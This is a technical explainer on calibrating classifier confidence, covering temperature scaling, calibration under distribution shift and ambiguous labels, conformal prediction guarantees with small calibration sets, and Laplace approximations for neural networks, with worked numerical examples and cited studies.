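*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) describes a case where temperature scaling was the wrong choice for tree-based models predicting which customers would leave a telephone company. Training gave extra weight to the rarer outcome, which pushed the probabilities towards two separate peaks, and temperature scaling failed to correct this. With two classes, temperature scaling leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged and can't shift all the predictions in one direction. Isotonic regression worked best for four of the five models. A single data set is weak evidence for isotonic regression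 in general, but this case shows that advice based on neural networks may not apply to other models.

### A corrected confidence describes a group

Even a perfectly fitted map is accurate only on average over the cases that share an output. Suppose 90% of the calibration images with logits 3, 1 and 0 resemble image A, and the classifier is right on 68% of them. The other 10% resemble image B, and it is right on 20% of those. The classifier is then right on 63% of the whole group, so a confidence of 0.63 is calibrated, but it is slightly too low for images like A and far too high for images like B.

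If images like B became more common in use, the average would fall and the map would be wrong for the group too. Three studies of image classifiers show that how much this matters depends on the model.

### From overconfident to underconfident networks

Temperature scaling became popular after Guo and colleagues compared recalibration maps in 2017 on 19 combinations of a network and an image or text data set. Most of the networks were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling with 5,000 calibration images reduced the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3%. Histogram binning reduced it to 2.7% but raised the error rate from 28% to 35%. Matrix scaling overfitted, raising the ECE to 25.5% and the error rate to 39%. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations, and in the other the ECE was already below 1%.

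Guo and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the overconfidence. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the log loss on those examples by making the network more confident. In one run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images rose, so the network was becoming more accurate but less calibrated.

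This led to a worry that networks would become more overconfident as they improved. Minderer and colleagues tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. They fitted each classifier's temperature on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and measured calibration on the other 40,000 and on altered and newly collected images. Several recent families, including the Vision Transformer (ViT), were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones, even after temperature scaling. The amount of data in the first stage of training made little difference to calibration. For one network, the ECE after scaling was 0.0185 with either 1.3 million or 300 million images.

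Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident. They compared these with ViT, ResNet and Swin Transformer, using a tenth of the ImageNet validation images to fit four recalibration maps. Before recalibration, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021, making the more accurate network also the better calibrated.

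Isotonic regression and a smooth map made of spline curves did better still on ImageNet. Splines also did well in *CalArena*. The isotonic result seems to conflict with that study, possibly because Hekler and colleagues used a version that fits one map for all classes together without changing the chosen class, and because they relied mainly on ECE.

The study can't identify the cause of the underconfidence because it tested only one trained version of each of six networks. Hekler and colleagues mention architecture, training data and training techniques as possibilities. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty about the correct class, may contribute. Minderer and colleagues found that it makes networks underconfident, and they recommended training without it and applying temperature scaling afterwards. A developer therefore has to measure whether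 a network is overconfident or underconfident, and should allow temperatures below 1.

### When the correction makes matters worse

Both groups also fitted their maps on ordinary ImageNet images and applied them to altered ones, including images with noise, blur or fog added at five levels of severity. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration error generally rose with severity, though more slowly for ViT and for larger networks. One underconfident family became better calibrated as the images got worse, but after temperature scaling its calibration error rose like that of the other families.

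Suppose, for example, that a network is right on 86% of clean images with an average confidence of 0.77. Recalibrating it with a lower temperature raises the average confidence to 0.86. On blurred images, accuracy falls to 65%. The average confidence there is 0.67 without recalibration, which is nearly correct, and 0.77 with it. The network's original low confidence was an error on clean images but happened to suit the blurred ones, and recalibration removed it.

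Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration could worsen the calibration of their newer networks on corrupted or deliberately difficult images. Averaged over 19 kinds of corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5. All the other recalibration maps also made EVA's calibration worse at those levels. Recalibration improved ConvNeXt's calibration on newly collected images similar to ImageNet, but worsened it on photographs that people had selected because an older network misclassified them. It helped ResNet and ViT on both sets.

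An underconfident network can still benefit from recalibration. Minderer and colleagues point out that such a network is biased towards one level of shift, and is worse calibrated when the data change little or not at all. The harm from recalibration also depends on how severe the shift is, which a developer rarely knows in advance. With labelled examples from the new conditions, the developer could refit the recalibration.

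The ImageNet results transferred poorly to medicine. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the networks to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, using data sets that ranged from 780 to more than 109,000 images. ResNet and ConvNeXt, which use convolution (small filters that move across the image), were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. Recalibration helped about as much on skin lesions as it had on ImageNet, but less on the other three tasks.

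Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable calibration methods here, ahead of isotonic regression and splines. Small calibration sets might explain this for the breast images, but probably not for the retinal scans. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images, calibration worsened along with accuracy in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The apparent robustness on ImageNet therefore seems to come from training on vast numbers of similar photographs, so a hospital could not count on it for its own scans.

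### Calibration when human labellers disagree

All of these methods treat the labels as correct. For many tasks, several people label each case and disagree, but the calibration set records only the majority's choice. Suppose 70% of dermatologists would call a certain kind of lesion malignant. The majority label is then "malignant" every time, so a map fitted to such labels assigns full confidence to that diagnosis.

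*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an artificial problem. In one of three groups of cases, 70% of labellers choose one class and 30% another. Temperature scaling on majority labels gave a temperature of 0.62. The ECE fell from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against majority labels, as in an ordinary test, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against the labels of randomly drawn individuals.

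The same bias appears with real labellers. CIFAR-10H contains about 51 people's labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. For one ResNet, fitting to the majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03, while fitting to the full distribution of labels gave 3.18. The ECE against individual labels was 4.3% at the lower temperature and 1.5% at the higher one. More flexible maps fitted to majority labels did no better than temperature scaling, so the bias came from the labels.

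When Tao and colleagues kept just one randomly chosen person's label for each calibration image, the ECE was again 1.5%. Even with one label per image, the labels reproduce people's disagreement across the whole set, and on average they give the same log loss as the full distribution. An organisation that already stores individual labels could therefore fit the map to those without collecting more.

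Tao and colleagues also propose a method for data sets that have only majority labels. It softens every label by an amount based on the model's average confidence. This reduced the ECE by 9% to 77% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. However, the method uses no information about how much people disagree, so a developer can't be sure the amount of softening is right. Their results on skin images are weaker evidence because the dermatologists' labels were simulated.

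The size of the effect is less certain for language. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared the two kinds of label for three image classifiers and three language models. The language models were tested on two sets of ambiguous sentence pairs, where 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Majority labels gave a worse Brier score in all nine comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.003 for images and 0.045 to 0.134 for language. The pattern was the same with isotonic regression.

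However, Dogah fitted the temperature for the full distribution on cases from the same collection as the test cases, and the other temperature on a separate validation set, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between the cases. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on the same cases from the same sentence collection, though with other models, and the Brier scores differed by only about 0.02. For images, the two studies agree closely.

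Whether individual opinions are the right target depends on what the confidence is for. If a biopsy will later settle whether a lesion is malignant, the biopsy results are better labels than the majority view or individual opinions. Many judgements about the meaning of a sentence have no such test, and the spread of opinion may then be the best available standard.

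## What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration examples, as recalibration does, to build a prediction set, which is a list of classes or a range of values. The user chooses an error rate α, such as 10%, and the set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of data, as long as the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable. Recalibration can make a model's probabilities more accurate, but it gives no guarantee for new cases.

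Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the approach between 1996 and 1999, according to the history by Angelopoulos and Bates. Their original version, full conformal prediction, refits the model for every possible answer. Most users now choose split conformal prediction, a version from 2002 that leaves the trained model unchanged.

### The split conformal algorithm

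Split conformal prediction needs a score that is high when a label fits an input badly. For a classifier, the simplest score is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the score of the correct label for each of the n calibration cases.
2. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
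3. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and keep each label that scores no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.90. A prediction set then contains every class with a probability of at least 0.10. Images A and B both have scores of 0.16, 0.89 and 0.96 for the three classes, so both get a set with the first two classes, even though image B is unlike the training data.

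If the calibration set is too small, k is larger than n, so there is no k-th score and the method has to keep every label. This happens with fewer than nine calibration cases at α = 0.1 and with fewer than 99 at α = 0.01.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is based on ranking the 99 calibration scores together with the score of the new case's correct label, which is not yet known. Because the cases are exchangeable, every order of these 100 scores is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest.

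The prediction set contains the correct label when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. If there are no ties, this happens exactly when the new score is among the 90 lowest of the 100, which has a probability of 90/100. In general,

P(correct label in the set) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Rounding k up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, and ties can only raise it further. The "+ 1" matters most in small samples. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula selects the tenth smallest score. Without the "+ 1", it would select the ninth, which gives coverage of only 9/11, or 82%.

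The argument requires a model and a score that do not depend on the calibration cases. If the model were trained on them, their scores would tend to be lower than those of new cases, so the threshold would be too low.

The proof does not require the model to be accurate. Even random scores would give 90% coverage, but each label would then have about a 90% chance of entering the set, so an ImageNet classifier would list about 900 of its 1,000 classes. A good score gives the same coverage with far fewer labels.

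Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, show that any method that reaches the chosen coverage for all exchangeable data is a form of conformal prediction with some score, so choosing a method amounts to choosing a score. They also show that the sets are smallest on average when the score is one divided by the true probability of the label given the input. If a classifier's probabilities are correct, the score 1 − p, where p is the probability it gives the label, ranks labels in the same order and gives the same sets. Better probabilities can therefore make the sets smaller, but the coverage guarantee does not depend on them.

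### Scores for classes and intervals

The score 1 − p gives small sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that it tends to give too little coverage on hard groups of inputs and too much on easy ones. Adaptive prediction sets are meant to reduce this imbalance. Their score for a label is the sum of the class probabilities from the most probable class down to and including that label. For probabilities that round to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the scores round to 0.84, 0.96 and 1.

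To build a set, the method adds classes in the same order until their total probability reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the first class is not enough and the second brings the total to 0.96, so the set has two classes. The method uses the calibration cases to determine the threshold because the model's probabilities are rarely exactly right. If they were, a threshold of 0.90 would give at least 90% coverage for every input.

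For a regression model that outputs a single number, the simplest score is the absolute error. If the threshold is 7, every prediction gets an interval of plus or minus 7, whether the case is easy or hard. Dividing the error by an uncertainty estimate for the input makes the interval wider where the estimate is higher. For example, with a prediction of 50, an uncertainty estimate of 4 and a threshold of 1.8, the interval is 50 ± 7.2. Almost any uncertainty estimate can be used, including the output of a second model that predicts the size of the error or the variation in repeated runs.

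Conformalised quantile regression starts with a model that predicts the two ends of the interval. For 90% coverage, these are the 5% and 95% quantiles, the values that the answer should fall below 5% and 95% of the time. Training such a model requires a loss that weights errors differently depending on their direction. For the 95% quantile, each unit of error adds 19 times as much to the loss when the answer is above the prediction as when it is below, so the average loss is lowest when 5% of answers lie above. A trained model that outputs only one number therefore needs extra training to use this method.

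The predicted quantiles are seldom exact, so conformal prediction corrects them with the score

s = max(lower end − y, y − upper end)

where y is the true answer. If the predicted interval runs from 40 to 60, an answer of 63 scores 3 and an answer of 50 scores −10. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, derives this score as the smallest amount by which both ends must move outwards for the interval to contain the answer. The method then moves both ends of each new interval by the threshold. A threshold of 4 widens this interval to 36–64, and a threshold of −2 narrows it to 42–58. Angelopoulos and Bates prefer this method to dividing by an uncertainty estimate where both are possible, because an estimated standard deviation may have no fixed relation to the quantiles.

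### Controlling errors other than a missed label

In some tasks an answer can be partly right. A model that outlines a tumour in a scan may find most of the tumour's pixels and miss the rest. For these tasks, conformal risk control measures a loss, here the share of tumour pixels missed, instead of whether the set misses the answer. The loss must have an upper limit B and must never increase as the set grows. In this example the set is the outlined area, and lowering the cut-off for calling a pixel "tumour" enlarges it, so the share missed cannot rise.

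The developer chooses the smallest outlined area for which the average loss on the calibration set is no more than

α − (B − α)/n

The subtracted term keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below α even if the new case has the worst possible loss, B. With B = 1, α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration scans, the average loss on the calibration set must be no more than 0.0991. Hulsman shows that if the loss is 1 for a missed label and 0 otherwise, this procedure gives the same sets as split conformal prediction. With 99 cases, for example, the limit is 9/99, which allows nine misses and makes the 90th score the threshold.

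This guarantee also holds only on average. A 10% average loss could mean that the model misses a tenth of every tumour, or that it misses one tumour in ten completely and finds the other nine in full.

Selective prediction needs a different procedure, because the error rate among answered cases does not always fall when the model answers fewer cases. Angelopoulos and Bates use a method called learn then test, which computes an upper confidence limit for this error rate at each confidence cut-off. The method starts at the strictest cut-off and loosens it step by step, stopping before the limit exceeds α. With a probability chosen in advance, such as 95%, the error rate among answered cases is then at most α.

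Conformal prediction can also flag unfamiliar inputs. The score then measures how unusual an input looks, and the calibration set contains only ordinary inputs. On average, at most a share α of new ordinary inputs will score above the threshold and be flagged. In one example, Angelopoulos and Bates set a 10% limit on falsely flagging harmless online comments, and the detector caught 70% of the toxic ones. Only the 10% limit is guaranteed. The share of unfamiliar inputs caught depends on the score, and a detector whose score used only the logits would miss image B.

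### Full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction needs separate labelled cases for training and calibration, which is wasteful when labels are scarce. Full conformal prediction uses every labelled case for both. For each possible label of a new input, it adds the input with that label to the data, refits the model on all n + 1 cases and computes their scores. It keeps the label if the new case's score is no higher than the k-th smallest score.

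When the trial label is correct, the new case is exchangeable with the others and the model has trained on all of them equally. The rank argument therefore still applies, provided the order of the training cases does not affect the fitted model.

Full conformal prediction refits the model once per possible label for every new input, which means 1,000 refits per image on ImageNet. It needs even more if each score must come from a model that was not trained on the case it scores. Methods such as cross-conformal prediction and the jackknife+ are a compromise that uses all the data with fewer refits.

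In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) reduced the computation time of full conformal prediction for image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They kept CLIP fixed and refitted only a small classifier on its feature vectors. They estimated that refitting this classifier by ordinary gradient descent would take about 500 seconds per ImageNet image. A classifier that can be updated quickly for one added case took 0.33 seconds.

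Removing implausible labels first cut the time to about 0.03 seconds. A conformal predictor that needs little compute compares the image with the class names and discards labels at an error rate of 0.5%. Full conformal prediction then tests the remaining labels at an error rate of α − 0.5%. The chance that either stage removes the correct label is at most the sum of their error rates, which is α.

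Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu compared this method with split conformal prediction on 11 data sets, redrawing the calibration images 50 times. Split conformal prediction used half of these images to train the small classifier and half to set the threshold. At α = 0.1, the new method gave a single label for 68% of images, compared with 64% for the split version, although its average set was slightly larger (2.3 labels compared with 2.2). Its coverage was at least 89.5% in 82% of runs, compared with 77% for the split version. Full conformal prediction without the first stage reached that coverage in only 78% of runs, so most of the gain seems to come from the slightly cautious division of the error rate.

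The proof of the guarantee does not strictly apply to the fast classifier, which only approximates a complete refit, but exact versions gave almost the same results.

### Coverage for a particular input or group

The coverage guaranteed by the rank argument is an average over both the calibration cases and the new case, and is also called marginal coverage. Coverage can be high in one group and low in another, as in the earlier example of two patient groups, so 90% marginal coverage does not mean that a particular set has a 90% chance of containing the answer.

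No method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input without further assumptions, although such a guarantee would be better. Vovk proved a result of this kind in 2012, and Tibshirani and colleagues give a short proof.

An input that has no chance of occurring twice, such as a scan with particular values for every pixel, will not appear in the calibration set. If all K labels were equally likely for this input and nothing else changed, the calibration data would still have the same distribution. The method would therefore have to produce prediction sets for this input with the same average size as before.

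In the second world, a set with m of the K labels contains the correct one with probability m/K. Coverage of 90% therefore requires sets that average at least 0.9 × K labels, and the sets must be just as large on average in our world. For ImageNet, the average must be at least 900 of the 1,000 classes. Listing every class 90% of the time and none the other 10% would give the same coverage and average size. In regression, the answers in the second world can be spread over an interval of any length, so the prediction intervals must have infinite average length.

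The result rules out a guarantee that holds for every data distribution. If we instead assume that the answer depends linearly on the input, with normally distributed errors of constant variance, the standard prediction interval has exact coverage at every input. That coverage is no longer guaranteed if the assumption is wrong.

Coverage for groups is a more realistic aim. If images like B come from a different scanner, a hospital can run split conformal prediction separately for each scanner, and each will have at least 90% coverage on average. It can do the same for classes, for instance to give cancers the same coverage guarantee as healthy tissue. The class of a new case is unknown, so the method compares each candidate label's score with the threshold for that class. At α = 0.1, a class with fewer than nine calibration cases has no finite threshold and must appear in every prediction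 set.

Separate calibration becomes impractical when groups are numerous or overlap, such as age bands, sexes and hospitals. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, analyses an alternative in which a quantile regression on the calibration scores makes the threshold depend on d features of the input. Coverage can then fall short of the target, but for any group that these features can describe, the shortfall is at most of the order of

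√( α(1 − α)/g × d log n / n )

where g is the group's share of the population. The possible shortfall for a group with 1% of the cases is therefore ten times as large as for the whole population. Duchi also shows that no method can improve on this rate in general.

Uneven coverage is easy to overlook. Braun and colleagues created a regression problem in which only one of eight input features affected how noisy the answers were. With conformal intervals of constant width, coverage at individual inputs differed from the 90% target by an average of 9.8 percentage points. A common measure that compares coverage between clusters of inputs showed a gap of only 1.6 points, hardly more than the 1.4 it gave for ideal intervals. Their own classifier-based test gave an estimate of 9.1 points. In their further comparison on 12 regression data sets, more even coverage often came with larger prediction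 sets.

### Coverage with one calibration set

A hospital normally calibrates a model once and then uses the same threshold for every patient. The model's coverage is then fixed, and may be above or below 90% depending on which cases happened to be in the calibration set.

We can work out how much this coverage varies if the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties. Let F(s) be the probability that the correct label of a new case scores no more than s, so that a threshold of q gives a coverage of F(q). If we apply F to the score of a random case, the result is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because a score has a 30% chance of being among the lowest 30%, and likewise for any other percentage. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, so the coverage has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n independent uniform random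 numbers.

For that number to lie close to a value u, k − 1 of the others must be below u and n − k above it. Counting the ways to arrange this gives the probability density

n! / ((k − 1)! (n − k)!) × uᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, a standard result that *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) uses. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the average coverage from the rank argument. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only this mean. The lower tail gives the chance of drawing a calibration set that yields unusually low coverage. If scores can tie, Hulsman proves that coverage is at least as good as this distribution implies.

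For a 90% target, the formula gives these values:

| Calibration cases | Threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Largest score | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 20% |
| 50 | 46th smallest | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 90.0% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 200 | 181st smallest | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.0% | 0.9 points | Under 0.001% |

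Average coverage for the smallest calibration sets is above 90% because of rounding. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the exact excess, which is zero when (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

With ten cases, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, so coverage is below 85% only if all ten are among the lowest 85% of possible scores. The probability of this is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

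### Does the guarantee mislead its users?

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that this variation makes the usual guarantee misleading in medicine. Researchers often advertise that conformal prediction works with calibration sets of any size, which is attractive where labelled cases are scarce. But a hospital would get the guaranteed average coverage only if it kept recalibrating with new cases. One that calibrates once may get much lower coverage for as long as it uses the model.

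They tested this with a classifier that assigns images of colon tissue to nine types. They calibrated it many times with different small sets of images and measured the coverage each time on a large test set. With ten calibration images and a 90% target, 19% of the calibration sets gave less than 85% coverage, although the average coverage was above 90%. With 200 images, none did.

The 19% is almost exactly what the Beta distribution predicts, so the experiment confirms the theory and reveals no new failure of the method. The criticism of how people describe and use the guarantee is convincing, because a clinician who hears "90% coverage with any number of cases" could reasonably believe that ten cases are enough.

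One remedy is to use a larger calibration set, together with a guarantee that applies to that particular set. Duchi gives an elementary proof of a known bound: for n calibration points and target coverage 1 − α, coverage is at least 1 − α − γ with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nγ²). Kladny and colleagues consider such guarantees useful only for very large calibration sets.

How large the calibration set must be depends partly on the formula. Suppose a hospital has 200 calibration cases, sets a 90% target and accepts a 5% risk that the guarantee fails. The bound above guarantees only 81% coverage, and a sharper one, also from Duchi, guarantees 82%. The Beta distribution, which is exact when there are no ties, gives about 86%. By this last calculation, about 120 cases are enough to be 95% sure of at least 85% coverage. That is a moderate number for many hospitals, though not for those that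 treat rare diseases.

A developer can also choose a higher threshold to allow for an unlucky calibration set. Hulsman gives the rule for choosing it, and *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the same idea to correct for small samples. With 99 calibration cases, using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives at least a 95% chance that coverage will be 90% or more. Average coverage rises to 95%, so the sets are larger than an ordinary 90% guarantee requires.

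Even this correction fails with ten calibration cases. If the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, there is still a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that coverage is below 90%, and the only higher threshold keeps every label. At least 29 cases are needed for 95% certainty that coverage reaches 90%. The reply to Kladny and colleagues therefore works for moderate calibration sets but not for the smallest ones, where their warning matters most. They exempt methods such as learn then test from their criticism because these already account for variation between calibration sets.

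Full conformal prediction is harder to repair in this way. Duchi cites a proof that it cannot guarantee coverage for the data set in hand without stronger assumptions. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), which applies the method to polynomial approximations of a function, notes that such guarantees are possible if the fitting procedure is stable, meaning that adding or removing one case barely changes the fitted model. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu observed steadier coverage with full conformal prediction, which is encouraging but not a general guarantee.

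More calibration cases do not make coverage even across inputs. They also do not help if future patients differ from the calibration cases, although weighted and online versions of conformal prediction can handle some kinds of change. Guaranteeing coverage for each group separately multiplies the number of cases required. A hospital with 200 calibration scans split evenly among ten patient groups has only 20 per group. That is enough to guarantee 90% coverage in each group on average over possible calibration sets, but too few to be 95% sure that the hospital's own set gives at least 90% coverage in a given group.

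## What can the trained weights reveal about uncertainty?

Recalibration and conformal prediction treat images A and B alike when they use only the logits. The network's weights provide further evidence, because many other weight settings would usually have fitted the training data about as well. If those settings give similar predictions for image A but varied predictions for image B, the epistemic uncertainty is higher for B. A developer can estimate this variation from the trained network and its training data, without a calibration set.

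### Averaging over plausible weights

Bayesian statistics turns this idea into a calculation. A prior distribution P(w) gives the plausibility of each weight setting w before training, and usually favours small weights. The likelihood P(data | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

P(w | data) = P(data | w) × P(w) / P(data)

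A Bayesian prediction averages the class probabilities of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

P(class k | x, data) = ∫ pₖ(x, w) × P(w | data) dw

If the plausible settings disagree about an input, their average prediction is less confident than most of the individual predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg note that with unlimited data, the posterior would concentrate and this kind of uncertainty would vanish.

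Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution. The Laplace approximation uses a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. David MacKay applied this 18th-century idea to neural networks in the early 1990s.

### The Laplace approximation step by step

The first step is to identify the trained weights as the peak of the posterior. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and reversing the signs gives

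−log P(w | data) = −log P(data | w) − log P(w) + constant

The first term on the right is the total log loss on the training data. If each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance γ², the second term is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2γ², plus a constant. This is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many developers already use. The training loss L(w), including the penalty, is therefore the negative log posterior up to a constant, so the weights w* that minimize the loss maximize the posterior.

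The second step approximates the loss near w* by a quadratic function. The slope is zero at a minimum, so the linear term disappears:

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature in every direction.

The third step undoes the logarithm. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)), which is a normal distribution with mean w* and covariance Σ = H⁻¹. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* gives the variance along a single direction of curvature, and this 2025 paper's formula is easy to read:

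variance = 1 / (curvature from the data + 1/γ²)

Suppose the last layer of our image classifier uses two features, and the logit of the first class is 0.3 times the first feature plus 0 times the second. The second feature was zero in every training image, so weight decay shrank its weight to zero. Image A has features (10, 0) and image B has features (10, 10), so both get a logit of 3.

In the last layer, each training image adds p(1 − p) times the square of a weight's feature to the curvature for that weight, where p is the probability of the class. An image like A, with p = 0.84, adds about 13 for the first weight and nothing for the second. With 38 such images and a prior variance of 1, the variance of the first weight falls to about 1/501, or 0.002, while that of the second stays at 1.

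### From uncertain weights to a corrected confidence

To find the effect on a logit, the method linearises the network, which means replacing it with a straight-line approximation around the trained weights:

z(x, w) ≈ z(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

J(x) contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights for input x. A linear function of normally distributed weights is also normally distributed, so each logit keeps its original value as its mean and gets a variance σ² from the matrix J Σ Jᵀ.

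The network is already linear in the last layer's weights, so the derivatives with respect to them are the features. The variance is 10² × 0.002 = 0.2 for image A and 10² × 0.002 + 10² × 1 ≈ 100 for image B. The logits are identical, but their variances are very different because image B contains a feature that the training images lacked.

The last step averages the class probabilities over this spread. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a standard shortcut for two classes. It replaces the curve that turns logits into probabilities with a cumulative normal curve of similar shape, for which the average has an exact formula, and then converts back. The result is the original probability formula with each logit divided by

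√(1 + πσ²/8)

The same correction can be used as an approximation with more than two classes. If all three logits have a variance of 0.2 for image A and 100 for image B, the divisors are 1.04 and 6.3. The confidence falls from 0.84 to about 0.83 for image A and about 0.43 for image B. In this example, the correction works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input.

The correction never changes the predicted class when there are only two classes, but it can when there are more and the variances of their logits differ. For example, a logit of 3 with variance 100 becomes 0.47, while a logit of 1 with no variance stays at 1 and is now the larger of the two. A developer can also draw random logits from the normal distribution and average their softmax probabilities, which accounts for correlations between the logits.

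### Making the curvature affordable

The exact Hessian has two practical problems. One is that training seldom ends at a true minimum. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, points out that the loss of a real network curves downwards in some directions, where the formula would give a negative variance. The usual replacement is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix,

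G = Σₙ J(xₙ)ᵀ Cₙ J(xₙ)

where Cₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits for training case n. This matrix leaves out the second derivatives of the network itself, so its curvature is never negative.

G is also the exact curvature of the linearised network's training loss, apart from the prior. This helps explain why predictions should use the linearised network too. Drawing full sets of weights from the normal distribution and running the original network with them often causes severe underfitting, where the averaged predictions fit even familiar data badly. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) traces the linearised version to a 2019 proposal to fix this problem.

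The other problem is the size of the curvature matrix. For a network with 10 million weights, it has 100 trillion entries and would take up 400 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Practical versions therefore simplify the matrix or apply it to fewer weights. The table shows the storage needed for one layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has a million weights.

| Version | What it keeps | Numbers stored for the layer |
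|---|---|---|
| Full | The relation between every pair of weights | 1 trillion |
| Kronecker-factored | One matrix for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs | 2 million |
| Diagonal | Each weight's own curvature | 1 million |
| Last-layer | Curvature for the final layer only, in any of these forms | None, unless it is the final layer |

The Kronecker-factored version uses the fact that, for one training case, the gradient for the weight from a layer's input i to its output j is aᵢ × gⱼ, where aᵢ is the input value and gⱼ is the gradient at the output. The curvature for two weights depends on the average of a product of two input values and two output gradients. The approximation averages the product of the inputs and the product of the output gradients separately, then multiplies the two averages, as if the products were independent.

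A last layer with 512 features and ten classes has 5,120 weights, so even its full matrix has only about 26 million entries. Daxberger and colleagues compared many combinations on small image data sets and found that the diagonal version did much worse than the Kronecker-factored one. For already trained networks, treating only the last layer as uncertain usually worked better than treating all layers as uncertain, because it caused less underfitting. Their software uses a Kronecker-factored last layer by default. *laplax* (2025) is a similar package for the JAX programming framework.

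The last-layer version is also much faster. Kristiadi and colleagues timed predictions for the CIFAR-10 test images at 1.2 seconds with the plain network, 1.7 seconds with last-layer Laplace and 151 seconds with a Kronecker-factored approximation of all layers. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) reports a similar advantage in electricity monitoring. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi used the method to measure how much an explanation of a classifier's answer varies between plausible weight settings. When they treated only the last layer as uncertain, producing these explanations took about as long as producing a single ordinary one.

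Researchers disagree about how far a developer can simplify the curvatures. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) says that drastic simplifications cause little loss, and replaces all the separate curvatures with one number. But diagonal versions perform poorly, including in the language-model tests below, which is evidence against that claim as a general rule.

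### Overconfidence far from the training data

The best-known theoretical argument for the Laplace approximation concerns ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. If we multiply an input by an ever larger number δ, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between its logits grow in proportion to δ. The network's confidence then approaches 1, even if the input is nothing like the training data. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this because it divides the growing gaps by a fixed number.

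With uncertain weights, the spread of the logits grows too. For two classes, let the logit be aδ and its standard deviation sδ. The corrected logit is then

aδ / √(1 + πs²δ²/8)

and as δ grows it approaches a / (s√(π/8)), which is finite. Confidence therefore levels off below 1. Kristiadi and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for two-class ReLU networks, and showed that it holds even if only the last layer's weights are uncertain.

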